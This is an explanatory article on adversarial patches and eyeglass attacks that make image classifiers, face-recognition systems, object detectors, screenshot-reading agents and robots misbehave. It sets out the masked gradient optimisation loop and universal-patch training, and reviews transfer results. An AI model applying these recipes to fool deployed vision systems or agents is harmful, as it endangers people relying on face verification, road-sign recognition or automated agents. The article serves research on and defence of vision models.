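# Adversarial patches and eyeglass attacks: perturbations confined to part of an image

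## What it means to attack only part of an image

An adversarial patch is a pattern that covers a small part of a picture and makes an image-recognition system misclassify the whole picture. Brown, Mané and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, classified the photograph as "banana" with 97% confidence. Then they put a sticker computed for the attack on the table and took another photograph. The network classified this one as "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in plain view.

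Other researchers have put patterns of this kind on spectacle frames, clothes and road signs. In each case the attacker controls only one region of the picture. The altered pictures are adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Much of the research on adversarial examples concerns faint changes spread over the whole picture instead.

### Scores, loss and gradient

To a computer, a colour photograph is a long list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and in the usual format each is a whole number from 0 to 255 (programs often rescale them to run from 0 to 1). A picture 224 pixels on a side comes to 150,528 numbers. A classifier is a function that takes such a list and gives one label from a fixed set. The network first computes a score $z_c$ for every class $c$ in the set. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that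 add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The label is the class with the largest share. The 97% for "banana" is one such share. People tend to read it as the chance that the label is right, but the formula doesn't guarantee that. Because the shares must add up to 1, raising the score for "toaster" far enough lowers the share for "banana", even if the banana's own pixels don't change.

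Training a classifier requires a loss, which measures how wrong an output is. A common choice is $L(x,y) = -\log p_y$, where $x$ is the picture, $y$ is its correct label, and $p_y$ is the share the classifier gives that label. The loss is about 0.03 when this share is 0.97 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that goes into the calculation, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. Engineers train a network by taking the slopes with respect to its weights, which are its adjustable internal numbers, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and uses the same software to compute the slopes with respect to the pixels. Shifting the pixels in the direction that raises the loss reduces the correct label's share.

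Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$$

Every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount $\epsilon$, depending on the sign of its slope. A classifier labelled a picture of a panda "gibbon" when $\epsilon$ was no larger than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Later attackers mostly take many smaller steps, clipping the values after each one so that none differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$ or leaves the 0–255 scale. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reviews this procedure. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label $t$ reduces $L(x,t)$ instead.

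*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which coined the term "adversarial examples", framed the task as a search for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. Changes that a person can hardly see caused a varied set of photographs to be classified as "ostrich". Random noise was much less damaging. Even when it made handwritten digits hardly readable to people, 51% were still classified correctly, while far fainter computed changes caused every digit to be misclassified.

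Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a mostly arithmetic explanation for why faint changes can have such large effects. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, and the weights have an average size of $m$. If every value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction its weight favours, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$, which can be large even when $\epsilon$ is too small to notice, because $n is enormous. This is probably not the full explanation, and in 2019 Wiyatno and colleagues still considered the cause an open question with several rival accounts. The problem also persists, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates for the type of network that long dominated image recognition.

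### Two limits on the attacker

An attacker who could change every pixel by any amount could replace a photograph of a banana with one of a toaster, which would teach us nothing. Researchers therefore limit the changes. The classic limit is $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which means that no single value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Every pixel may change, but only slightly, so the picture looks the same to a person.

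A regional limit restricts which pixels the attacker may change, rather than how much each may change. Outside a chosen region, the altered image $x'$ must equal the original $x$ exactly. Inside it, the attacker may set each pixel to any valid value. When the region is connected and the attacker replaces its contents outright, the result is a patch.

The two limits are easy to compare for a model whose score is a plain weighted sum. If each of the picture's 150,528 values can move by 1/255 of its range, the movements add up to about 590 full ranges. Suppose that a value inside a patch can move, on average, half its range in the useful direction. Then about 1,180 values can change the score by the same amount. That is just under 400 pixels, or a square 20 pixels on a side, which covers less than 1% of the picture. This is only a rough guide to scale, because real networks are not weighted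 sums and the weights under the patch may be larger or smaller than average.

*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), a paper on face recognition, treats patches and small-change attacks as two families and calls the second "gradient-based". The label is a little misleading, since people who design patches usually use gradients too. The families differ in which pixels the attacker may change and by how much. An attack can also be limited in both ways at once. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) studied software agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. Somebody who posts a picture on social media controls only that picture's pixels on the victim's screen. The researchers also kept their changes to the picture faint so that the post would look harmless.

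### Who is in a position to do this

The usual small-change limit assumes that an attacker can edit the image file after the camera has taken it and before the model receives it. Few people who want to fool a camera can do that. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, the 2016 paper that introduced the printed glasses, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues contrasted these people with spammers, who write the whole email. A person in front of a camera controls only their own appearance, and the lighting, pose and distance also affect what reaches the model.

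Road signs are a similar case. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who can reach the sign but not the car's systems. The attacker also can't control the background, which changes as the car approaches. Very faint changes to the sign are no use, because the camera may not register them and printers don't reproduce colours exactly. The attacker therefore has to make strong changes to a limited surface.

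A strong change is visible, but Brown and colleagues doubted that this matters much, because many systems run without a person checking each input, and a passer-by who notices the sticker may take it for art. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make an undetectable change, and found no compelling example.

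Their paper makes a good case for studying patches, but it also raises a problem for patch researchers. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. At a guarded checkpoint, they argued, a good prosthetic disguise that also fools the guard is better than a pair of glasses that fools only the computer. The record of real attacks mostly supports their argument. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reports that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face-verification steps in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks or used deepfakes or other people's photographs and videos. NIST also describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers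 found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by simple means such as cropping and blurring, without optimisation.

Unlike a bag over the sign, a computed pattern lets people still recognize it as a stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny. Whether this is worth the effort depends on the attacker, and for most attackers so far it apparently has not been.

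### Classifiers, face-recognition systems and detectors

The criterion for success depends on the kind of system. An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack, such as the toaster sticker, succeeds only if the classifier outputs the particular wrong label that the attacker chose.

A face-recognition system can be a classifier whose classes are people. The systems that Sharif and colleagues attacked assigned a probability to each enrolled person and chose the most probable, but could reject the face if that probability fell below a threshold. Some systems assume that every face belongs to an enrolled person (closed-set recognition), while others must also handle faces of people who aren't enrolled (open-set recognition). *FACESEC*, a framework for testing how well face recognition withstands attack, covers both. An attacker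 may want to avoid being recognised as themselves (dodging) or to be recognised as a particular other person (impersonation). Dodging should be easier, because any wrong answer is enough. A strict threshold makes impersonation harder still but doesn't prevent dodging, since a rejected face is also unrecognised.

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, instead of one label for the whole image. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is there, while an appearing attack makes it report one that isn't. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to report their sticker as a toaster and still detect the other objects in the scene, because it doesn't have to choose a single label. Hiding an object is harder because, as NIST explains, the attacker has to defeat the classification in many boxes of different sizes, while a classifier gives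 only one label. The early road-sign stickers ran into this problem, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a test in which they failed against the best detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues then extended their method to a detector.

Papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an attempt. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and got the wrong label they wanted in 100% of the images they took in the laboratory and 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car. A car records many frames on its way past one sign, so 84.8% is not the chance that a car would drive through the junction.

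### What the attacker knows

In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. This assumption is generous to the attacker, but NIST defends it as a way to test a system against the worst case, and Eykholt and colleagues argued that someone could reverse-engineer a close copy of the model from a car.

In the black-box setting, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. If these include the scores, the attacker can change the input slightly and estimate the slopes from how the scores respond. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can still search for where the label changes. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is practical against an online service, but much less so for an attacker who has to print a new sticker for every try.

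Alternatively, the attacker can compute the attack on a surrogate model that they can inspect and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target model, which they cannot inspect. Szegedy and colleagues found that attacks often transfer, though very unevenly. Among six small models for handwritten digits, examples computed on one model fooled another in 2% to 87% of cases. For face recognition, *FACESEC* found that accurate knowledge of the target's architecture is significantly more important for choosing a surrogate than knowledge of its training data.

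### From glasses to robots

The earliest entry in the table of physical attacks compiled by Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* is the printed glasses of 2016, which were made for one wearer. In the same year, *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) described a single faint change that fools a network on most pictures, but it changed every pixel. In 2017, Brown and colleagues combined the two ideas in a universal patch, one pattern meant to work on many different images. The road-sign stickers also date from that year. Patches against person detectors followed in 2019 and printed T-shirts in 2020. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) recounts that by 2022 designers had patches that repeat like tiles, so that clothes cut from the printed cloth would work from several angles. The newest targets are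 systems that act on images from a camera or screen. Aichberger and colleagues attacked computer-operating agents in 2025, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) considers an attacker who can place one patch in a robot's field of view but cannot alter its model or its instructions. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) put a patch 25 centimetres square under an object that a simulated robot had to handle. For the model on which they had computed the patch, the share of tasks completed fell from 95.5% to 32.5%. A random patch lowered it to about 62%, so roughly half of the drop came from having any patch there at all.

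## The mask, and how the pixels inside it are chosen

An attacker who is confined to one region has to settle which pixels may change and then find values for them. One formula describes every picture that such an attacker can produce:

$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot \delta$$

Here $x$ is the original picture and $x'$ is the altered one. The region mask $M$ is a grid the size of the picture, with 1 wherever the attacker may change a pixel and 0 elsewhere. In a colour picture, the same 0 or 1 applies to all three of a pixel's numbers. The pattern $\delta$ is also the size of the picture, but only the part inside the region matters. The sign $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $1 - M$ swaps the zeros and ones. Suppose a pixel's original value is 0.4 and the pattern's value there is 0.9. Where $M$ is 0, the result is $1 \times 0.4 + 0 \times 0.9 = 0.4$. Where $M$ is 1, the result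 is 0.9, so the pattern's value fully replaces the original.

*LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), a study of small visible patches, marks the attacker's region with ones, while *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) marks it with zeros. The attack is the same, but anyone who copies a mask from one program to the other without flipping it will alter everything except the patch. *PatchCleanser* also uses a set of masks, one for each place the patch could be, because a defender doesn't know its location in advance.

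### Replacing pixels or adding to them

The formula replaces pixels outright, as an opaque sticker does. An attacker can instead add a limited change to the pixels that are already there:

$$x' = x + M \odot \eta, \qquad |\eta_i| \le \epsilon$$

Without the bound $\epsilon$, the two formulas would allow the same pictures, because any new value equals the old value plus some difference. The bound keeps the region looking roughly as it did before. It also ties the attack to a particular picture, since the attacker has to start from that picture's pixels.

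*IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) compared replacing the pixels in a region with changing them slightly, using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The region was a square 84 pixels on a side, or 14% of the picture, and an attempt succeeded if the classifier labelled the photograph "toaster". Two methods that replace the pixels succeeded in 93.6% to 100% of attempts, depending on the method and which of four classifiers it attacked. Changes of at most 16/255 in a region of the same size succeeded in 96.5% to 98.8% of attempts against three of the classifiers and 70.5% against the fourth. An attacker with full access to the model and a fairly large region therefore often doesn't need strong changes.

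A numerical bound is evidently a poor measure of what people notice. Dutta and Zhang showed pairs of altered and original photographs to 28 people with a background in machine learning, who picked out the bounded patches 94.5% of the time. Dutta and Zhang's own method has no fixed bound. It starts from the original pixels, penalises changes where the eye would notice them, and keeps each pixel's base colour. The participants picked out only 4.2% of these patches, although the method produced the label "toaster" in at least 99.1% of attempts.

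### A connected region or scattered pixels

Some attacks limit only the number of changed pixels, $k$, and let the attacker scatter them anywhere in the picture. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) changed 50 of the 50,176 pixels in each photograph, or 0.1%. Two standard classifiers then mislabelled 98.2% and 95.8% of the test photographs, including those they had mislabelled before the attack. Any wrong label counted, and the attacker could query the model up to 10,000 times for each photograph. The changed pixels are clearly visible as specks. *σ-zero* (2024) explains that researchers use such attacks to find out how few input values can mislead a model, and don't try to hide the change.

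When the pixels can be scattered, much of the difficulty lies in choosing $M$. A 32 × 32 square fits into a 224 × 224 image in 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions, so a computer could try them all, but there are about $10^{170}$ ways to choose 50 pixels. Gradients help less than usual because each entry of the mask must be exactly 0 or 1, so the mask can't be adjusted in small steps.

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, get round this by giving every pixel an adjustable score. They improve the scores with gradients and set $M$ to 1 at the $k$ pixels that score highest. A small change in the scores usually doesn't change which pixels score highest, so the search tends to get stuck. If the mask stays the same for three steps and the attack still fails, the search restarts with random scores. Croce and colleagues use no gradients. They swap some of the chosen pixels for others at random, give the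 new ones random extreme colours, and keep the swap if it lowers the loss. Their random search did better than a gradient method that had full access to the same two classifiers and raised the error to 87.0% and 81.2%.

For most objects, a connected sticker is far more practical than scattered printed specks, since each speck would have to line up with a single pixel of the camera's image. Zhong and Liu do mention faulty pixels on an LED screen as a physical case of scattered changes.

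### A worked example with a linear score

Suppose that an attacker can choose between a patch and a faint change to the whole picture. For a linear score, we can calculate how far each one moves it. Take a grey picture 224 pixels on a side, with 50,176 values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and let the score be

$$s = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Assume that the weights $w_i$ differ only in sign, and call their shared size one weight unit. Assume also that the attacker knows the signs.

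Suppose first that every pixel may change by up to 8/255, a limit that researchers often use in tests of robustness. The attacker raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. The score moves by at most

$$50{,}176 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 1{,}574 \text{ weight units.}$$

The true figure is slightly lower if some pixels are already so close to black or white that they can't move the full distance.

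A 32 × 32 patch covers 1,024 pixels, or about 2% of the picture. The attacker sets each of these to 0 or 1, so the gain depends on their original values. If those values were evenly distributed between 0 and 1, the longer of each pixel's two possible moves would be at least 1/2 and would average 3/4. If the sign of every weight matches the longer move, the score changes by 1,024 × 3/4 = 768 weight units, a maximum that an attacker would rarely reach. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the pixel values, the average useful move is 1/2 and the total is about 512.

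Under these assumptions, the faint change moves the score two to three times as far as the patch, but this result depends heavily on $\epsilon$. With the figure of 512 for the patch, the two are equal at an $\epsilon$ of about 2.6/255, and the patch moves the score further at any smaller $\epsilon$.

Equal weights also make the patch's position irrelevant, which is unrealistic. If the weights under the patch were about three times the average size, the patch would have the same effect as the faint change of 8/255. In a trained network, which isn't linear, the effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others.

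### The masked gradient loop

Because of that dependence, an attacker can't read the best colours off a list of weights and has to search for them. For one photograph, one position and one target label $t$, the white-box search goes like this:

1. **Initialise.** Fill $\delta$ with starting values, such as zeros, random numbers or the original pixels.
2. **Paste.** Compute $x'$ from $x$, $M$ and $\delta$.
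3. **Run the model.** Feed it $x'$ and compute the loss $L(x',t)$, which is small when the target label gets a large share.
4. **Take the gradient.** Compute the slope of the loss with respect to every number in $x'$.
5. **Zero it outside the region.** Multiply the slopes by $M$.
6. **Update.** Move $\delta$ a small step against the remaining slopes.
7. **Clip.** Set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, so that every pixel has a valid colour.
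8. **Repeat** from step 2 until the target's share is high enough or the steps run out.

Steps 5 to 7 fit into one line, where $\alpha$ is the step size:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\delta - \alpha \, M \odot \nabla_{x'} L(x',t)\big)$$

Suppose a pixel inside the region has the value 0.98 and a slope of −2, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The update gives 0.98 + 0.10 = 1.08, and clipping reduces this to 1. A pixel outside the region does not change, whatever its slope. Step 5 follows from the formula for $x'$. The pattern affects the picture only through $M \odot \delta$, so the slope with respect to $\delta$ is zero wherever $M$ is zero.

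The same method works with existing attacks. Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (*Regional Image Perturbation Reduces L_p Norms of Adversarial Examples*, 2020) took an ordinary whole-picture attack and multiplied each of its updates by a mask, changing nothing else. Their version adds changes to the original pixels, and the only limit on the size of those changes is the range of valid colours.

Karmon and colleagues used a slightly different loss. At each step they raised the target's score and lowered the score of whichever class was leading. They worked with the scores before softmax, where raising one class doesn't automatically lower the rest, and found that this made the search faster. Their patch was 42 by 42 pixels in a 299 by 299 picture, about 2% of the area, and they put it near a corner to keep it off the main object. Each attempt used a different combination of photograph, target and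 position. The network gave the target label with at least 90% confidence in roughly three out of four attempts, and gave some wrong label in 98%.

Those figures come from a version of the loop without the clipping step, so the patches could contain values outside the range from 0 to 1, which no printer or screen can produce. When Karmon and colleagues moved a finished patch by one pixel, the network returned to the original label with high confidence. The patch also failed on other photographs unless they copied a wide border of the original picture along with it.

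### From one picture to many

The fragile patches failed elsewhere because the loop had tested them in only one place on one picture. Brown and colleagues, who made the toaster sticker, wanted a universal patch, so they changed what the loop minimises.

For a single picture, the attacker looks for the $\delta$ that minimises $L(x',t)$. Now let the photograph $x$, the position $\ell$ and the rotation and scale $\tau$ vary at random. Write $\delta_{\ell,\tau}$ for the patch after the computer has rotated it, resized it and moved it into position, and $M_{\ell,\tau}$ for the mask that goes with it. The altered picture is then

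$$A(\delta, x, \ell, \tau) = (1 - M_{\ell,\tau}) \odot x + M_{\ell,\tau} \odot \delta_{\ell,\tau}$$

This is the original formula with a mask that moves and turns with the patch. The attacker wants one $\delta$ that does well on average over all the random choices, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for that average:

$$\hat\delta = \arg\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\ell,\tau}\big[L(A(\delta,x,\ell,\tau),\,t)\big]$$

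Since the loss is $-\log p_t$, minimising it is the same as maximising the average logarithm of the target's share, which gives the objective that Brown and colleagues used:

$$\hat\delta = \arg\max_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\ell,\tau}\big[\log p_t(A(\delta,x,\ell,\tau))\big]$$

The method is a form of expectation over transformation, which optimises a pattern for its average effect over random changes such as position, angle and size. Other researchers had already used it to make 3D-printed objects that fooled classifiers from many angles. Brown and colleagues also varied the photograph.

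Nobody can compute this average exactly, so each pass through the loop draws a few photographs, positions, rotations and scales, pastes the patch accordingly, and averages the resulting slopes. Rotating or resizing a patch makes each new pixel a weighted average of old ones, so the software can still calculate slopes for the patch's own pixels.

Because the objective uses the logarithm of the target class's probability, raising that probability from 0.1% to 1% improves the objective as much as raising it from 10% to 100%. This strongly steers the search towards fixing the cases where the patch has almost no effect. The objective doesn't include the photographs' correct labels, so the attacker can use unlabelled pictures.

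Karmon and colleagues made universal patches in much the same way, but with their own loss and a new random photograph and position at each step. These patches were much more robust than the ones they made for a single picture. They tested patches for 14 target classes on 100 new photographs, always in the bottom right corner. The target was the top label in 74.1% of attempts when pixel values were clipped to real colours, and in 89% when they were not.

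Some targets were much easier than others, which an average success rate can hide. On photographs of bananas, the "baseball" patch succeeded 98% of the time and the "volcano" patch only 6%. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small patch can more easily imitate a class with distinctive local detail than one that depends on the overall shape of a scene. They tried only a small share of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so this is a guess.

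### The toaster experiments

Brown and colleagues tested their method on five ImageNet classifiers: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They optimised one patch on all five models together and tested it on the same five. In another setup, they optimised and tested a patch on a single model. For the black-box test, they optimised a patch on four of the models and tested it on the fifth. They used an ordinary picture of a toaster as a control, because a classifier might reasonably answer "toaster" when there is a toaster in the scene.

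They pasted each patch digitally at random positions on randomly chosen photographs, with 400 photographs for each patch size. Each attempt used one patch on one photograph and succeeded if the model gave the target label. With 400 attempts, a measured success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

Larger patches succeeded more often. According to Karmon and colleagues' account of the results, a white-box patch had to cover about 10% of the picture to work in about 90% of the tested conditions. In a 224 × 224 pixel picture, that is a square about 71 pixels wide. A disguised patch needed to cover about 35% for a similar result. The toaster picture was much worse than the computed patches at fooling the models, so the computed patches did not work only by adding a recognisable toaster to the scene.

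Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a universal patch must be much larger to succeed reliably in the black-box setting than a patch fitted to one picture, one position and one known model, where any wrong label will do. This is expected because the universal patch has to work across pictures, positions and unknown models, and produce a chosen label.

They also printed the patch and tried it on Demitasse, a third-party image-recognition app for phones. It had some effect, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the image, and they give no success rate. The test combined an unknown model with printing, and they hadn't adjusted the patch's colours for printing. They suggest that this may explain the weak result, but the test can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of printing.

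### Transfer to models the attacker has not seen

The held-out model in the toaster experiments was one of five broadly similar in design. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, ran a much broader test. They computed ten patches, each with a different target label, using three surrogate models together (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet). Their objective is the one above, with the three models' losses added up. They used only 20 training photographs for each patch and left out photographs of the target class, since a photograph that already shows a cup doesn't help the search find a patch that produces the label "cup". Each patch was 50 pixels on a side, about 5% of the picture. During the search, they rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees and shifted it by up to 68 pixels in each direction.

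They then pasted the ten patches on 5,000 photographs and tested 127 models. On the three surrogates, the target label was the top prediction in 25.6%, 43.1% and 61.0% of attempts. On three other ordinarily trained models, GoogLeNet, MobileNet and Inception-v3, the figures were 9.0%, 1.7% and 10.6%. Three models trained on adversarial examples with small changes gave the target label in at most 0.5% of attempts.

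The patches still caused many errors. GoogLeNet's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 46.9%, and even the three specially trained models lost between 13 and 16 percentage points. Part of any such loss comes from covering the object, which a blank square would also do, so Pintor and colleagues tested random patches too. These did less damage than the computed ones. On GoogLeNet, the target was among the five highest-scoring labels in 32.6% of attempts. The patches often raised the target's score on a model that wasn't used to compute them, but not enough to make it the top label.

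Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested the same ten patches on ten classifiers, including two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square tiles and combines information from distant tiles, whereas a convolutional network builds up its result from small neighbourhoods. All three surrogates are convolutional networks. The table gives averages over the ten patches for nine of the classifiers.

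| Classifier | Used to make the patches? | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Target label on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | yes | 66.6% | 10.5% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-18 | yes | 76.1% | 29.8% | 46.1% |
| AlexNet | yes | 64.6% | 8.4% | 26.3% |
| VGG-16 | no | 78.3% | 46.5% | 11.7% |
| GoogLeNet | no | 76.5% | 47.4% | 10.9% |
| ResNet-50 | no | 82.7% | 60.9% | 7.0% |
| MobileNet-V2 | no | 78.1% | 51.6% | 4.5% |
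| ViT-B/16 | no | 85.1% | 82.7% | 0.7% |
| Swin-Tiny | no | 85.7% | 83.7% | 0.7% |

Kumar and Agarwal's patches had almost no effect on the transformers, but they were computed on three older convolutional networks. The result shows that those patches failed to transfer, not that transformers resist patches in general. When Dutta and Zhang computed patches on Swin-Tiny itself, the two methods that replace pixels reached their target in 99.7% and 99.8% of attempts. Those patches were larger, at 14% of the picture, but size doesn't account for the whole gap. Against the related Swin Transformer Base, Dutta and Zhang's own method still succeeded at least 90.7% of the time with patches of 4% or more, and 72.2% of the time with patches of 2%.

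Kumar and Agarwal found that the patches were more effective when they also added random noise to the picture. The target label was the top prediction in 28% to 30% of attempts on ResNet-50, up from 7%, and in 4% to 6% on ViT-B/16. Noise alone would hardly ever produce one particular label out of 1,000, so the noise and the patch probably do interact. Accuracy also fell, but this is harder to interpret because the comparison doesn't include pictures with noise and no patch.

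An attacker who will accept any wrong label succeeds much more often. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) pasted one of the ten patches, "plate", at random positions on photographs that the model had classified correctly. The label changed for 39% of the photographs on ResNet-50 and 37% on EfficientNet-B1, neither of which was used to make the patch. When the patch was half as wide, the ResNet-50 rate fell to 19%. Choosing the position well raised the rates further. As with the accuracy figures, some of these errors come from the patch hiding the object.

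Some papers report much better transfer, but mostly on easier tests. Ozbulak and colleagues found that, on average, 76% of their examples still fooled a second model when they confined the changes to part of the picture. But they had selected photographs for which an attack on the whole picture already transferred, computed a separate change for each one, and used regions covering 17% to 45% of the pixels. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, report success rates from 40% to nearly 100% against four transformers, and take this as evidence of transfer from convolutional networks. The study doesn't really test such transfer, because the patches appear to have been optimised separately for each transformer. The patches also covered 30% to 60% of the picture, and the study didn't compare them with random patches of the same size.

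*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) uses a trained generator network to produce patches covering about 8% of the picture, and reports black-box success above 99% on both convolutional networks and transformers. However, its training procedure includes black-box evaluations, so the attack may depend on repeated queries to the target as well as on transfer.

Results from related tasks fit the more pessimistic figures. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that, for models that label every pixel of a street scene, a patch was practically useful only against the model it was made for. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of attacks on whole images, describes a targeted attack that always worked on its surrogate but transferred poorly to other designs, apparently because it had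 overfitted to the surrogate's features. The review also found that giving every surrogate equal weight, as Pintor and colleagues did, is not the best way to combine them.

An attacker who can query the target model can get around this problem. Dutta and Zhang computed a patch on ResNet-50, then refined it with up to 12,000 queries to the target. This produced a wrong label in 89% to 97% of attempts on five other convolutional networks. However, the patches covered 14% of the picture, and any wrong label counted as a success.

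## Why a small region can outweigh the rest of the image

Karmon and colleagues placed patches covering only 2% of the picture away from the main object, and the classifier still usually gave the label they wanted. Researchers have proposed four explanations. A patch may be the strongest signal in the picture for a network that must choose one label (salience). It may influence most of the network's late features (receptive fields) or produce abnormally large internal values (over-activation). In a transformer, it may also receive high attention from every other part of the picture. All four explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

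### Salience

Brown and colleagues, who introduced the toaster sticker, suggested that it works because it is salient. A photograph can show several things, but only one label counts as correct in training, so the network has to learn which item stands out most. On this account, the sticker is a stronger sign of a toaster than a real toaster is. Many of Karmon and colleagues' universal patches fit this idea, since they look like miniature versions of the target class, with fur or eyes.

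But Karmon and colleagues doubted the explanation, and tested it on 2,800 pictures with a universal patch in the bottom right corner. They adjusted each whole picture in gradient steps, either towards its original label or away from the attack's target label, and recorded where the adjustments were largest. If the patch dominated the decision, the most heavily adjusted square of the patch's size should usually overlap it. The two overlapped in only 0.13% to 5.4% of cases, depending on the kind of patch and the measure, compared with about 2.7% for a randomly placed square.

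This is weaker evidence against salience than it seems. A gradient shows how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, not how much the pixel already contributes. If the score is linear, a pixel's gradient is its weight, whatever value the attacker gives the pixel. A patch could therefore supply most of the "toaster" score without having larger gradients than the background. Attribution methods are meant to estimate these contributions, and *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that high attributions concentrate on localised attacks. In a photograph of a yawl, the people on board were among the top 2% of positive attributions until a patch was added.

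Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, compared two ways of choosing a label from the same ResNet-50 features. With the usual final layer, a toaster patch lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 55.0%. With a vote among the 20 training images whose features were most similar, the patch lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 59.3%. The vote reduced the loss in accuracy by about a quarter, so most of the damage was probably already in the features before a label was chosen.

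### How far one region reaches

Each layer of a convolutional network computes its features from small neighbourhoods of the previous layer, so a feature's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it, grows from layer to layer. In ResNet-50, the last features have receptive fields 483 pixels on a side (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020, *PatchGuard*). The usual input image is only 224 pixels on a side, so a patch almost anywhere can influence most of these features.

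For such a picture, ResNet-50 ends with a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors $f_i$. It averages them and applies a linear layer with weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each class. Because both steps are linear, applying the layer to each vector first gives the same score:

$$z_c = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49}\left(w_c \cdot f_i + b_c\right)$$

Each of the 49 locations therefore has its own scores and "local prediction". Xiang and colleagues used this to see how far the effect of a patch spreads. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a patch covering 3% of the picture raised the share of wrong local predictions from 15.3% to 56.4%. On the full 1,000 classes, it rose from 59.9% to 84.4%. The patch has the area of about one and a half of the 49 locations, so its effect spread well beyond its own position.

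But reach can't fully explain the effect. On the ten-class set, the final label was wrong for 99.1% of the pictures, even though nearly 44% of local predictions were still correct. The affected locations must have influenced the final label more than their number suggests.

### Very large internal values

An average gives every location the same weight, but a large enough value at one location can still dominate the result. Suppose each of the 49 vectors gives the correct label a lead of one unit over the target, and the patch changes only four of them. The other 45 still give the correct label a total lead of 45 units, so the patch succeeds only if the four changed vectors give the target an average lead of more than 11.25 units.

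Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, turned this reasoning into a mathematical argument. Although the receptive field of a late feature is very wide, pixels near its centre have far more influence than those near its edge. The influence falls off roughly like a bell curve, whose width grows only with the square root of the number of layers. The patch's effect therefore concentrates around its own position, where it has to be very strong. If $\Delta_i$ is the change that the patch causes in $f_i$, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector, the quantity of interest is

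$$R = \frac{\max_i \|\Delta_i\|}{\mathrm{mean}_i \|f_i\|}$$

where the $f_i$ come from the picture without the patch. Yu and colleagues estimated that a successful attack on ResNet-50 needs an $R$ of at least 2.2. With patches covering 5% of the picture, 99.2% of the test images met this bound. Their derivation makes some strong assumptions, for example that the weight vectors of the two competing classes are at right angles, so 2.2 is an estimate and not a strict limit. They also found that the effect builds up with depth: a similar ratio rose from 1.05 in an early group of layers to 3.39 in the last.

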